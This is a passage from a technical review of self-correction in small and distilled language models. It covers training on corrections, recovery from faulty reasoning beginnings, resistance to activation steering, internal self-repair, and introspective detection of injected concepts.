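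Other results also show that the number of markers is an unreliable measure of correction. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B with long reasoning wrote fewer markers but kept roughly the same accuracy on new problems, so it may have dropped only doubts that had no effect. When markers were blocked, R1-Distill models used other words instead. Smaller models also use more markers than larger ones. Kim and colleagues report in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs* that, on AIME24, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model wrote "wait" 75% more often than the 14-billion-parameter one and "perhaps" more than three times as often. Size alone therefore can't explain a drop in markers after distillation into a smaller model, and a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the student corrects itself more.

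A model can also check its work with a test that can't reveal its mistake. In one AIME problem, a solver has to count the ways to fill a two-by-three grid with digits so that the rows add up to 999 and the columns, read downwards as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. Each column's digits must add up to 9, and the three digits in the top row must add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids. After self-distillation, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked out both conditions but left out the one on the top row when counting, and multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 to get 1,000. It then checked the example grid in the problem statement, which passed, as any valid grid would have, and kept its answer. The version trained with GRPO used the top-row condition and reached 45.

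Accuracy on new problems is a better guide than marker counts, because a student that had merely internalized its reasoning should keep its score. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 92.19% to 65.52% on MATH500 after training on solutions written with the answer in view, so it had clearly not just internalized its reasoning. But a lower score can come from more errors, fewer repairs or both, and these experiments provide almost no evidence to distinguish these causes, apart from the fall in doubt-driven corrections after training on confident solutions. The researchers never tested whether a self-distilled student could still recover from a faulty beginning that it could recover from before training.

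## Experiments that train self-correction into small models

Small models can learn to correct themselves if their training text contains corrections. Training on Tsui's 5,306 examples had this effect on an 8-billion-parameter model, and other groups have trained models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters to revise answers or recover from faulty beginnings. Most of this training works to some degree, which suggests that small models aren't inherently incapable of self-correction. But headline scores often overstate the gains in self-correction, because training on corrections also improves first answers, and because a model can fix some errors just by solving the problem again.

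### What solving the problem again achieves

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 30% chance in the other half, so its first-pass accuracy is 60%. If it discards every first answer and solves each problem again without checking anything, it corrects 37.5% of its wrong answers. It also gets 25% of the problems it had solved wrong, so its accuracy stays at 60%.

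A repair rate therefore means little unless we know how many of the same errors a fresh attempt would have fixed. A net gain in accuracy after one revision is better evidence, because a fresh attempt by the same model would not improve accuracy on average. If the model was trained further between the first answer and the revision, the fair comparison is with a fresh answer from the trained model.

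With three or more attempts, a model can also take a majority vote over its answers. Huang and colleagues found that voting beats many methods of self-correction when both use the same number of samples. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems. One of the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B without further training, averaged 11% accuracy at first and between 7% and 12% after one revision, depending on which of four existing prompting methods was used. Voting over three or five samples brought only limited improvement.

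Their own method did better. The model first writes a structured description of the task, with its variables and constraints, and then uses it to solve the task again. This doubled average accuracy to 22%, but nearly all of the gain came from sorting words, where accuracy rose from 13.75% to 66.25%. Accuracy on the two AIME sets didn't change. In word sorting, the model corrected two thirds of its wrong answers and changed over a third of its few right answers to wrong ones. That looks more like solving the task again by a better method than like finding errors.

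### Training on second attempts

Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained two models with fewer than 4 billion parameters each on their own successful revisions, a method they call STaSC. Each model answers 500 factual questions, revises each answer, trains on the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and then repeats the cycle. Some variants also keep revisions that left a right answer right. The method uses no larger model, and it uses the answer key only to select training examples. The models are tested on another 500 questions.

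Phi3-mini seems to have learned to revise. In one variant, the untrained model wrote all the first answers, so first-pass accuracy stayed at 29.4%, and the trained model's revisions raised it to 37.4%. The trained model must have corrected at least 11% of the wrong answers, and more if it changed any right answers to wrong ones.

However, training also improved the model's first answers, even though the training loss covered only the text of revisions. When the trained model wrote both, its first answers peaked at 39.2% and its revisions at 39.4%, so they were about equally good. The comparison is rough because each figure is the best test score across rounds of training, picked separately for first answers and revisions. The scoring rule also counts any answer that contains the reference answer as correct, which favours revisions that name several candidates.

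Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no sign of learning to revise. When first answers were held fixed at the untrained model's 21.2%, its best revisions also scored 21.2%. With the most sampling, its first answers improved to 30.0%, but its revisions reached only 24.8%.

Wan and colleagues later tested STaSC on competition mathematics, a very different task from the factual questions in the original study. Over five rounds of revision on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model corrected no wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. On AIME 2025, it made neither kind of change. They also tested SuperCorrect, which trains small models on distilled solution templates and corrections. Their counts for the two competitions combined show seven answers corrected and one changed from right to wrong, although they describe its accuracy as flat.

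In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, a student model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, debated questions with three larger teachers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for up to four rounds. Models that answered wrongly reflected on their mistakes and received feedback from those that answered correctly. The student then trained on the correct responses. In a second stage, it trained on pairs of responses, one correct and one wrong, that followed the same earlier round of answers, reflections and feedback. This stage used *preference optimisation* to raise the probability of the correct response relative to the wrong one.

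On physics questions with ten options, the student scored 18.5% before distillation and 34.8% after it. A further round of reflection raised the score to 36.9%, and a round of criticising its answer in the role of a teacher raised it to 37.5%. The published scores are all multiples of 1/325, which suggests a test of 325 questions and net gains of seven and nine questions over the 34.8% score. Most of the improvement over the original model was in first answers.

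The paper's evidence that reflection data matter comes from students trained without the reflections, the feedback or both, which scored between 31.4% and 33.9% after reflecting on their answers. The paper concludes that these students could not correct themselves effectively, but it doesn't give their first-pass accuracy. If they began at 34.8%, like the full student, reflecting made them worse. If they began at 29.2%, the first-attempt score of a student that had completed only the first stage of training, they gained at least as much from reflecting as the full student did. The comparison shows that reflections and feedback improved the final answers, but not that leaving them out prevented self-correction.

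### Teachers that repair the student's work

In theory, the best training text contains the student's own errors followed by good corrections. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing computer commands and reading the results. Those results are outside feedback, so this is not self-correction in the strict sense. But nobody tells the agent whether its solution is right, so it has to decide what to check and what the outcome means.

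Luo and colleagues first examined ten existing agents. They rebuilt the state of the computer from when an agent first had a complete solution, and ran the official test on it. The agents then checked almost every solution. They accepted 90% of the right ones. They detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of those they detected, which left most of the errors in place.

They then trained three Qwen3.5 students of 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters, using the larger GLM-5.2 as the teacher. The student worked on each task until it had a complete solution. The teacher then took over from there, checked the solution, repaired it if necessary and checked again. The researchers kept only attempts that ended in success and trained the student only on the teacher's part. For the control, the teacher did the whole task itself. Both versions used the same tasks and the same number of examples, about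 7,500 per student. The test had 89 tasks, and the first three columns of scores are averages of three runs.

| Student | Before training | Trained on whole teacher solutions | Trained on teacher's checks and repairs | Before training, solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 37.1% |
| 27 billion | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 56.2% |
| 35 billion | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 50.6% |

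Luo and colleagues also measured first solutions separately from later repairs. Averaged over the three students, about 17% of first solutions were right before training, 19% after training on whole teacher solutions and 23% after training on checks and repairs. Later repairs raised these shares by 19.7, 24.0 and 27.0 points. Dividing these gains by the share of first solutions that were wrong gives net repair rates of roughly 24%, 29% and 35%.

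The trained students became better at repair, probably on harder cases, since they had already solved more tasks at the first try. Even ordinary distillation on whole teacher solutions raised the repair rate. Training on the teacher's repairs beat ordinary distillation by 7.1 points, of which 4.1 came from better first solutions and 3.0 from later repairs, so it evidently taught the students something about the tasks as well as about checking.

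Three fresh attempts by the untrained student, with a perfect judge to pick the right one, would match the trained student at 9 and 35 billion parameters, but not at 27 billion. In practice there is no perfect judge, and the extra attempts would increase the token cost. The trained students wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens, but in fewer turns, so they reprocessed less of the earlier interaction. On tasks that every version of a student could solve, their total token cost was 0.3 to 22.4% lower than before training. At equal token cost, the untrained student would therefore get no more than one attempt.

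They did test whether the errors have to be the student's own. They trained the 9-billion-parameter student on the teacher's continuations of solutions begun by four different models. The student scored 33.3% after training on continuations of its own beginnings and 29.2% after training on continuations of the teacher's. The gap is about four tasks out of 89, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.4 points over three runs, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between training on whole teacher solutions and training on repairs was clearer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software and was not part of the training, whole solutions lowered scores by 6 to 26 points, while repairs changed them by between −2.2 and +4.3 points.

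The wording of a correction may matter too. In *Med-REFL*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025) built training examples for medical questions by exploring many branches of reasoning and scoring each step by how often it led to the right answer. They then paired a bad step with a better one and had a model write the reflection leading from one to the other. Llama 3.1 8B learned more from reflections it had written itself than from those written by Qwen2.5-72B or GPT-4.1. They suggest that a student model learns more easily from text similar to its own.

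This doesn't mean that the student could have found the corrections alone, because the model writing the reflection already had both the bad step and the better one and only had to explain the change. The student did better when the stronger model handled another task, turning the spliced steps into a continuous train of thought. It reached 62.0% with GPT-4.1 doing this and 59.2% with the 8-billion-parameter model. All the comparisons measured accuracy on medical questions, so they don't show whose reflections led to more repairs.

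### Practice at recovering from faulty beginnings

A distilled student can also practise recovering from mistakes without a teacher. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found 2,147 training problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one wrong attempt and cut it at the point where the model's chance of still reaching the right answer was closest to 50%. They then trained the model to continue from that point, using a variant of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, that rewarded right answers.

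This raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. The same training reached only 40.7% when the model solved the same problems from the start. Training on 2,147 problems of medium difficulty, also solved from the start, reached 44.0%. This last model is a useful control because it improved almost as much without special practice at recovering from faulty beginnings.

For the recovery test, Kim and colleagues used 131 questions from MATH500 that every model had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once in 32 attempts. They took a wrong solution by each model, cut it at every 10% of its length from 10% to 90%, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. They did the same with correct solutions. The table gives accuracy at the 30% cut for the original model and four trained ones. The last of these was trained on wrong attempts cut at half their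 length, a way of choosing the cut that takes less computation.

| Further training | No beginning given | After 30% of a wrong solution | After 30% of a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Easy problems, from the start | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Medium problems, from the start | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Faulty beginnings, cut for even odds | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
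| Faulty beginnings, cut at half length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

The third and fourth models are equally accurate when they start from scratch, but the fourth scores 10.7 points higher when continuing from a faulty beginning. Better first-pass accuracy therefore can't explain the fourth model's advantage, which persisted when the beginning was cut at other points. The third model was more accurate than the original when starting from scratch, but it recovered slightly less well from faulty beginnings.

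What the models learned is less clear, because they also gained less from a correct beginning. The original model's accuracy was 32 points higher after a correct beginning than after a wrong one. After training on faulty beginnings, the gap was 19 or 16 points. A model that checked the beginning well would recover from wrong ones and still benefit from correct ones, whereas a model that ignored the beginning and solved the problem again would score about 53% either way. The trained models moved some way towards ignoring what they had already written. Their accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong beginnings, was only 2 to 3 points above the original model's.

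Solving the problem again would have beaten recovery for every model in the table, since all of them scored higher with no beginning than after a faulty one. Recovery is still useful in practice, where beginnings aren't marked as sound or faulty. The test also had each model continue from the first 30% of its own wrong solutions. If the trained models tended to go wrong later, their beginnings would contain fewer errors and be easier to continue from. Giving all five models the same faulty beginnings would rule this out.

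Yang and colleagues gave their models two sets of 500 flawed beginnings. One set came from Llama 3.1 8B's own low-scoring steps, and Gemini-3-flash wrote the other to be misleading. After training on reflections, which are examples of correction, Llama's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.4% on one set and from 14.6% to 17.9% on the other. A control version trained only on examples of good reasoning did slightly worse than the original on both. Huatuo-o1, an 8-billion-parameter medical reasoning model, showed the same pattern.

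The results of a second test were much less encouraging. Yang and colleagues took questions that the models had answered wrongly and added "Wait! I need to carefully rethink my earlier thought." The repair rate is the share of answers that a model changed multiplied by the share of those changes that were right.

| Model | Answers changed | Changes that were right | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
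| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| The same, trained on reflections | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Huatuo-o1 | 9.5% | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| The same, trained on reflections | 14.2% | 21.5% | 3.1% |

Training more than doubled the repair rate in both models, because they changed their answers more often and the changes were more often right. In an experiment with disturbed activations, by contrast, fine-tuning made a model attempt corrections more often without raising the share that succeeded. The trained models still left at least 97% of their errors uncorrected. The questions have five options, so a model that replaced a wrong answer at random would be right 25% of the time, and even the best of these models did worse than that when it changed its answer. In Self-Correction Bench, a prompt of this kind had led models to correct most planted errors, but it did very little for the models' own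 errors on hard medical questions.

First-pass accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 6.0 points for Llama and 4.2 for Huatuo-o1. Some of that gain may come from corrections in the middle of an answer, but the trained models also reasoned at greater length, so it is hard to attribute it all to correction.

### What retraining says about earlier distillation

A student that learns to recover from errors shows that a model of its size can have this ability, at least to the degree measured, which counts against the idea that compression leaves no room for self-correction. It does not show that the ability survived earlier distillation. Distillation may have removed the ability and the new training restored it, or the student may never have had it before the new training. The student may also have had the ability all along and used it more readily after training, in which case the earlier problem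 was an elicitation failure.

Quick learning doesn't show which of these happened, just as it didn't with the 800 examples that could instil or suppress the habit of voicing doubt. Tests before the retraining are more informative. Before it was retrained, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer 38.3% of the time when given the first 30% of a wrong solution, about three quarters of its accuracy without such a beginning. It therefore had some ability to recover from errors after DeepSeek's distillation. Kim and colleagues did not test the Qwen model from which DeepSeek made it, so it is unknown whether that model was better or worse at recovering.

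## Recovery from disturbed internal activations

Almost every test so far put the error in the text, where the model could read it. Researchers can also disturb a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, and see whether the model recovers. A student might learn from its teacher's text how to repair visible mistakes but still lack whatever helps the teacher withstand a fault in its own computation.

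### Pushing a model off topic

Activation steering, which Tsui used to study the self-correction blind spot, adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer and *d* is the direction for some concept, the later layers receive

$$h' = h + b\,d$$

instead of *h*, where *b* sets the strength. A small *b* changes little. A large one makes the model write about the concept whatever the question was, or write nonsense.

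McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used steering to push five models off topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic. While the models answered 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet, the researchers added the direction for one unrelated feature to the activations at every token. For each question, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers. Where features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract ones, because it is harder to tell when those have pulled an answer off topic.

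The disturbance continues throughout the response, so a model that returns to the question must answer it while still being disturbed. In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

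A judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. McKenzie and colleagues count a response as *endogenous steering resistance* if it restarts and the last attempt scores higher than the first. This excludes responses that drift back to the question without an explicit restart. They tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to responses that this judge had scored 8 or higher.

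### Making the disturbance equally hard

The same steering strength can barely affect one model and make another write gibberish. Neither model would restart often, because the first would have nothing to correct and the second couldn't write a coherent correction. McKenzie and colleagues therefore set the steering strength, *b*, separately for each feature in each model, so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. This is roughly like matching models on first-pass accuracy in mathematics problems. Without it, a stronger model might restart less often simply because steering had spoiled fewer of its answers.

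The choice of strength has a large effect. In a separate test, the researchers gave all features the same strength and varied it in ten steps. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in at most 2.7% of responses, compared with 7.4% when they set the strength separately for each feature. The 2.7% is only about six responses, but a lower rate makes sense because a uniform strength is too weak for some features and too strong for others.

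Equal averages don't make the disturbance identical, though. Most first attempts were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so an average of 30 might mean that a third of them scored about 90 and the rest about 0. Another model could reach the same average with answers that all scored about 30, which would give it less reason to start again. A model that silently resists steering would also need stronger steering to bring its average down to 30, so the calibration partly cancels out this resistance.

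### Restarts in five models

Only the largest model restarted often.

| Model | Steered responses | Steered layer | Layers still to come | Successful restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,877 | 33 of 80 | 47 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,512 | 19 of 32 | 13 | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4,914 | 22 of 46 | 24 | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4,668 | 26 of 42 | 16 | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4,948 | 16 of 26 | 10 | under 1% |

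When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses, and about half of those restarts led to a better score. The other models restarted in at most 1.2%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 responses, so the restarts were a reaction to the steering rather than a habit of speech. Four other judges also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. When it was steered with directions taken from Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features, it restarted in 3.6% of 278 responses.

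Even this model usually failed to recover. If about two thirds of its first attempts were derailed, it successfully restarted in roughly 6% of those. Some of the failures occurred because the original prompt didn't bring out an ability the model had. When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, it restarted in 31.7% of responses and succeeded in 14.8%. The same instruction had less effect on the smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues don't report how often the instruction caused needless restarts in unsteered answers.

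The choice of where to apply the steering also weakens the comparison between models. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 33 for Llama-3.3-70B after finding that it produced clearer restarts than layer 50, on which the autoencoder had been trained. That left 47 layers after the disturbance, compared with 24 or fewer in the other models, and they suggest that later layers may help to correct it. For Gemma-2-27B, they also tried two layers and chose the one with more restarts, but the restart rate still stayed below 1%.

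### What triggers a restart and what follows it

A restart could mean that the model detects something wrong in its activations, or that it is responding to the off-topic text it has already written. To test which, McKenzie and colleagues put the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses at the start of an unsteered model's replies.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under continuous steering, the same model restarted in 2% to 3% of responses to the same questions, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The steered rate is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers needed long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early. Reading the text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, so a restart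 alone is not evidence of introspection. Steering seems to interfere with both noticing the problem and fixing it.

McKenzie and colleagues give more weight to what happens after the restart, when the model stays on topic even though the steering continues. On-topic text tends to produce more on-topic text, so they compared three conditions for 447 episodes. A separate judge scored only the continuation, and its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the scale isn't comparable.

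| Condition, all under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| No text supplied | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The matched passage raised the score by 21.8 points, and the model's own corrected text was 45.8 points above the baseline. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could guide the model better than a generic passage, or from internal mechanisms that the correction triggers.

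Selection could also explain the difference. The paper counts an episode as steering resistance only if the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the model's own text was selected for success, while the continuations of the matched passage were not. About half of all restarts failed in the main experiment. If failed restarts scored 8.7, like responses with no text supplied, the average over all restarts would be about 32, barely above the 30.4 for the matched passage. The 32 is a guess, but a fair comparison should include the failed restarts.

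### Features that contribute to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features inside Llama-3.3-70B that help produce restarts. They paired each question with its own answer and then with the answer to a different question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful restart from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were no worse. As a control, they set to zero three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. The share with a successful restart then rose to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error.

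With nearly 5,000 responses per condition, the drop is unlikely to be chance, and removing randomly chosen active features did not have the same effect. But most restarts remained, and it is unclear what the 26 features do. Eight of them were more active when the answer matched the question, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a detector of off-topic text. Some have labels about hesitation or realising a mistake, but the labels are generated automatically and are often unreliable. Removing features of that kind could stop a model from writing "wait" without affecting whether it detects a problem.

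The 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of corrected responses as in ordinary responses. This fits a role in detecting off-topic text, but the features could just be responding to that text. A check on 20 new questions adds little because it had only about 240 responses per condition, of which 12 contained a successful restart before the removal and 9 after it.

### Teaching a small model to restart

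If a small model restarts less because its training text contained few restarts, training it on examples of restarts should help. McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses in which it went off topic, admitted this and then answered properly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these, mixed with normal answers in proportions from 10% to 90%, and computed the loss only from the admission onwards so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. In this report's terms, this is off-policy distillation on text with corrections. After training, they reset the steering strength so that first attempts were again equally hard.

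The model restarted more often when its training text contained more corrections, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. This was despite the training examples covering the same 38 questions as the test, so the model had already seen good answers to all of them. This looks like a student model copying the words of self-correction without the skill, and it is the paper's most relevant result for distillation.

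However, the model made more attempts at the same success rate, so successful restarts became more common. The steering also continued after each restart, which may limit the quality of second attempts. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in about half of its restarts under steering and about 95% without it, so even a model that corrects itself well can do poorly on this test. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the trained model off-topic text without steering, which would have shown whether it had learned to correct itself when nothing interfered. They also caution that they tried only one training method, which did not include steering.

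### Which Gemma models are distilled

McKenzie and colleagues say that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. The Gemma models look like a way round this, because they come from one family and only some of them began as distilled models. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, describes how it trained the three sizes:

| Size | Pre-training text | What the model learned to predict |
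|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2 trillion tokens | a larger model's probabilities for the next token |
| 9 billion | 8 trillion tokens | a larger model's probabilities for the next token |
| 27 billion | 13 trillion tokens | the actual next token |

The text consisted of web documents, code and scientific articles. Neither the teacher nor the student wrote it, so the training does not fit this report's definitions of off-policy or on-policy distillation. The documents may well contain mistakes and corrections, so there is no particular reason to expect this training to suppress them.

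The 27-billion-parameter model is also not a clean undistilled control. McKenzie and colleagues tested Google's instruction-tuned versions of the models. For the instruction tuning, the Gemma Team used answers written mostly by a larger model, and it also trained the models on their own text with the teacher's probabilities as targets. The team's description makes no exception for the largest size, so all three models probably went through both off-policy and on-policy distillation before the steering experiments.

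The largest Gemma model learned from ordinary text in pre-training and yet restarted successfully in under 1% of responses, so distillation in pre-training can't be the only reason for such low rates. The comparison can't show that distillation is harmless, because the rates were so low in all three models that a loss would be hard to see; Gemma-2-2B restarted in only five responses. Even if the largest model had restarted much more often than the others, its size and longer training would have explained the gap just as well.

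*Gemma 2* also includes a better comparison. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model twice on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, while the model trained from scratch averaged 60.3. Distillation probably caused the difference, since model size and the amount of training text were the same. But the team measured only benchmark scores, not recovery from disturbed activations.

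### Compensation that leaves no trace in the text

A network can also recover from a disturbance without writing anything about the disturbance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model the beginnings of factual statements and disabled one attention layer at a time. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers disabled each layer by replacing its output with the output it had produced on an unrelated prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss. Other later layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, lowered it less.

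This compensation happens while the network computes a single token. A verbal restart takes many tokens, and the model can read what it has already written as it goes. The judge in the steering experiments would miss compensation that doesn't appear in the text.

To measure such compensation, one has to know how much a part contributed directly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work with *logits*, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. They define

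$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of repair in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales the activations before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output tends to make the total activations smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains without the model having to detect a fault.

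Smaller models can be better at this. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied six undistilled Pythia models, which share their training data and its order. The models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The researchers disabled heads that fetch the right name until the direct loss was 0.5 logits, measured as the lead of the right name over the wrong one. My breakdown of the results for the smallest and largest models is approximate:

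| Change in the right name's lead, in logits | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss from the disabled heads | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Weaker suppression of the right name | +0.37 | +0.05 |
| Other parts and normalisation | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| Net change | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The small model ended up slightly better than before the damage, while the large one recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Much of the small model's advantage came from heads that normally suppress the right name. These heads respond to the signal from the disabled heads, so they suppress the name less when that signal weakens. The large model had much less of this suppression to reduce. When the direct loss was about 0.8 logits, the three smallest models again recovered all of it, and the three largest recovered between 32% and 46%.

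This reverses the pattern in verbal restarts, where only the largest model did well. The tests differ too much to treat the two kinds of recovery as a trade-off, and Gupta and colleagues studied one narrow task. But the results suggest that recovery isn't a single ability that grows with size. A small student could become worse at restarting an answer and better at compensating for a disabled head, or vice versa.

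### Compensation in teachers and students

No published study appears to have measured self-repair, in Rushing and Nanda's sense, in both a teacher and its distilled student. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) comes closest. It disabled parts of three teachers and their students, one at a time, while the models continued a series of numbers. Each student had half as many layers as its teacher. The figures give the average drop in a model's lead for the right number over a wrong one when a part was disabled, as a percentage of its normal lead.

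| Teacher and student | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B | 0.84% | 2.20% | 2.6 |

In every pair, the student lost more than its teacher. For three important kinds of attention head, the loss was 33% to 42% in GPT-2 and 73% to 88% in its student. Haskins and Adams conclude that the students have fewer fallback mechanisms and rely more on individual parts.

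These are net losses, so they don't show how much the rest of each network compensated. A student's head may do more of the work, in which case removing it would cause a larger loss even if compensation were just as good. Spreading the same work over half as many parts would alone double the average loss per part. In the GPT-2 pair, the student's normal lead was also smaller (3.75 logits against 6.11), which makes an equal loss 1.6 times as large as a percentage. Together, these two effects would give a ratio of about 3.3, not far below the 4.0 that Haskins and Adams measured. They had no undistilled model with the student's layout, so the rest of the gap could come from having fewer layers rather than from distillation. Minitron was also made by pruning its teacher before distillation, so pruning is another possible cause.

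*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examined the GPT-2 pair on the task with Mary and John. Earlier work had found five backup heads in GPT-2 that can take over when the heads that supply the name fail. All five are in layers that the six-layer student doesn't have. The student may still have backups, because functions can move to other layers during distillation. On a task about comparing years, a head in the student's fifth layer behaved much like one in the teacher's tenth, and the student kept most of the teacher's performance.

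On the names task, however, the student chose correctly in only 35.2% of cases, compared with 94.8% for the teacher, so it had no working process that a backup could have restored. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not disable heads and measure compensation on the years task, where the student still performs well enough for such a test to be informative.

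## Introspective reports and confidence in small and distilled models

Concept injection is a stricter test of introspection than counting restarts, because a model can restart in response to its own off-topic text. Researchers add the direction for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. If the model says yes before writing about bread, it can't have inferred the injection from its own text.

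### Asking about an injected concept

Lindsey (2026) tried this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the direction for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey injected the direction from just before that question until the end of the reply. A judge model counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept.

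Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate, the state caused it, and that influence stayed inside the network instead of passing through text the model had already written. The model must also have registered something about its state before putting it into words. A model steered towards love might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because steering has made that word likely. A yes-or-no question is harder to pass this way, because steering towards the word "love" doesn't make "yes" more likely. Lindsey treats success as indirect evidence, not proof, that the model registered its state.

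Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best, so the rate would probably be lower at a setting chosen in advance. None of the nine reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

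Among the other seven models, success did not closely follow capability. Models that had only been pre-trained did no better with an injection than without one. Versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to refuse less sometimes did better than the released versions, and sometimes raised many false alarms. So training after pre-training clearly matters, and the nine models differ in more than size. Lindsey's ranking is consistent with weaker models introspecting less, but we can't tell from it whether distillation plays any part.

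In another experiment relevant to self-correction, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the direction for bread before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to use its earlier activations to determine whether a word was its own. If so, a model could treat errors planted by researchers differently from its own, which is another reason not to use planted errors to measure everyday self-correction.

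### What open models detect

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false positive, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of injections at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't reliably identify it, and then guess. Detection alone might still help models correct mistakes, since the word "Wait" by itself was often enough to prompt a correction in Self-Correction Bench.

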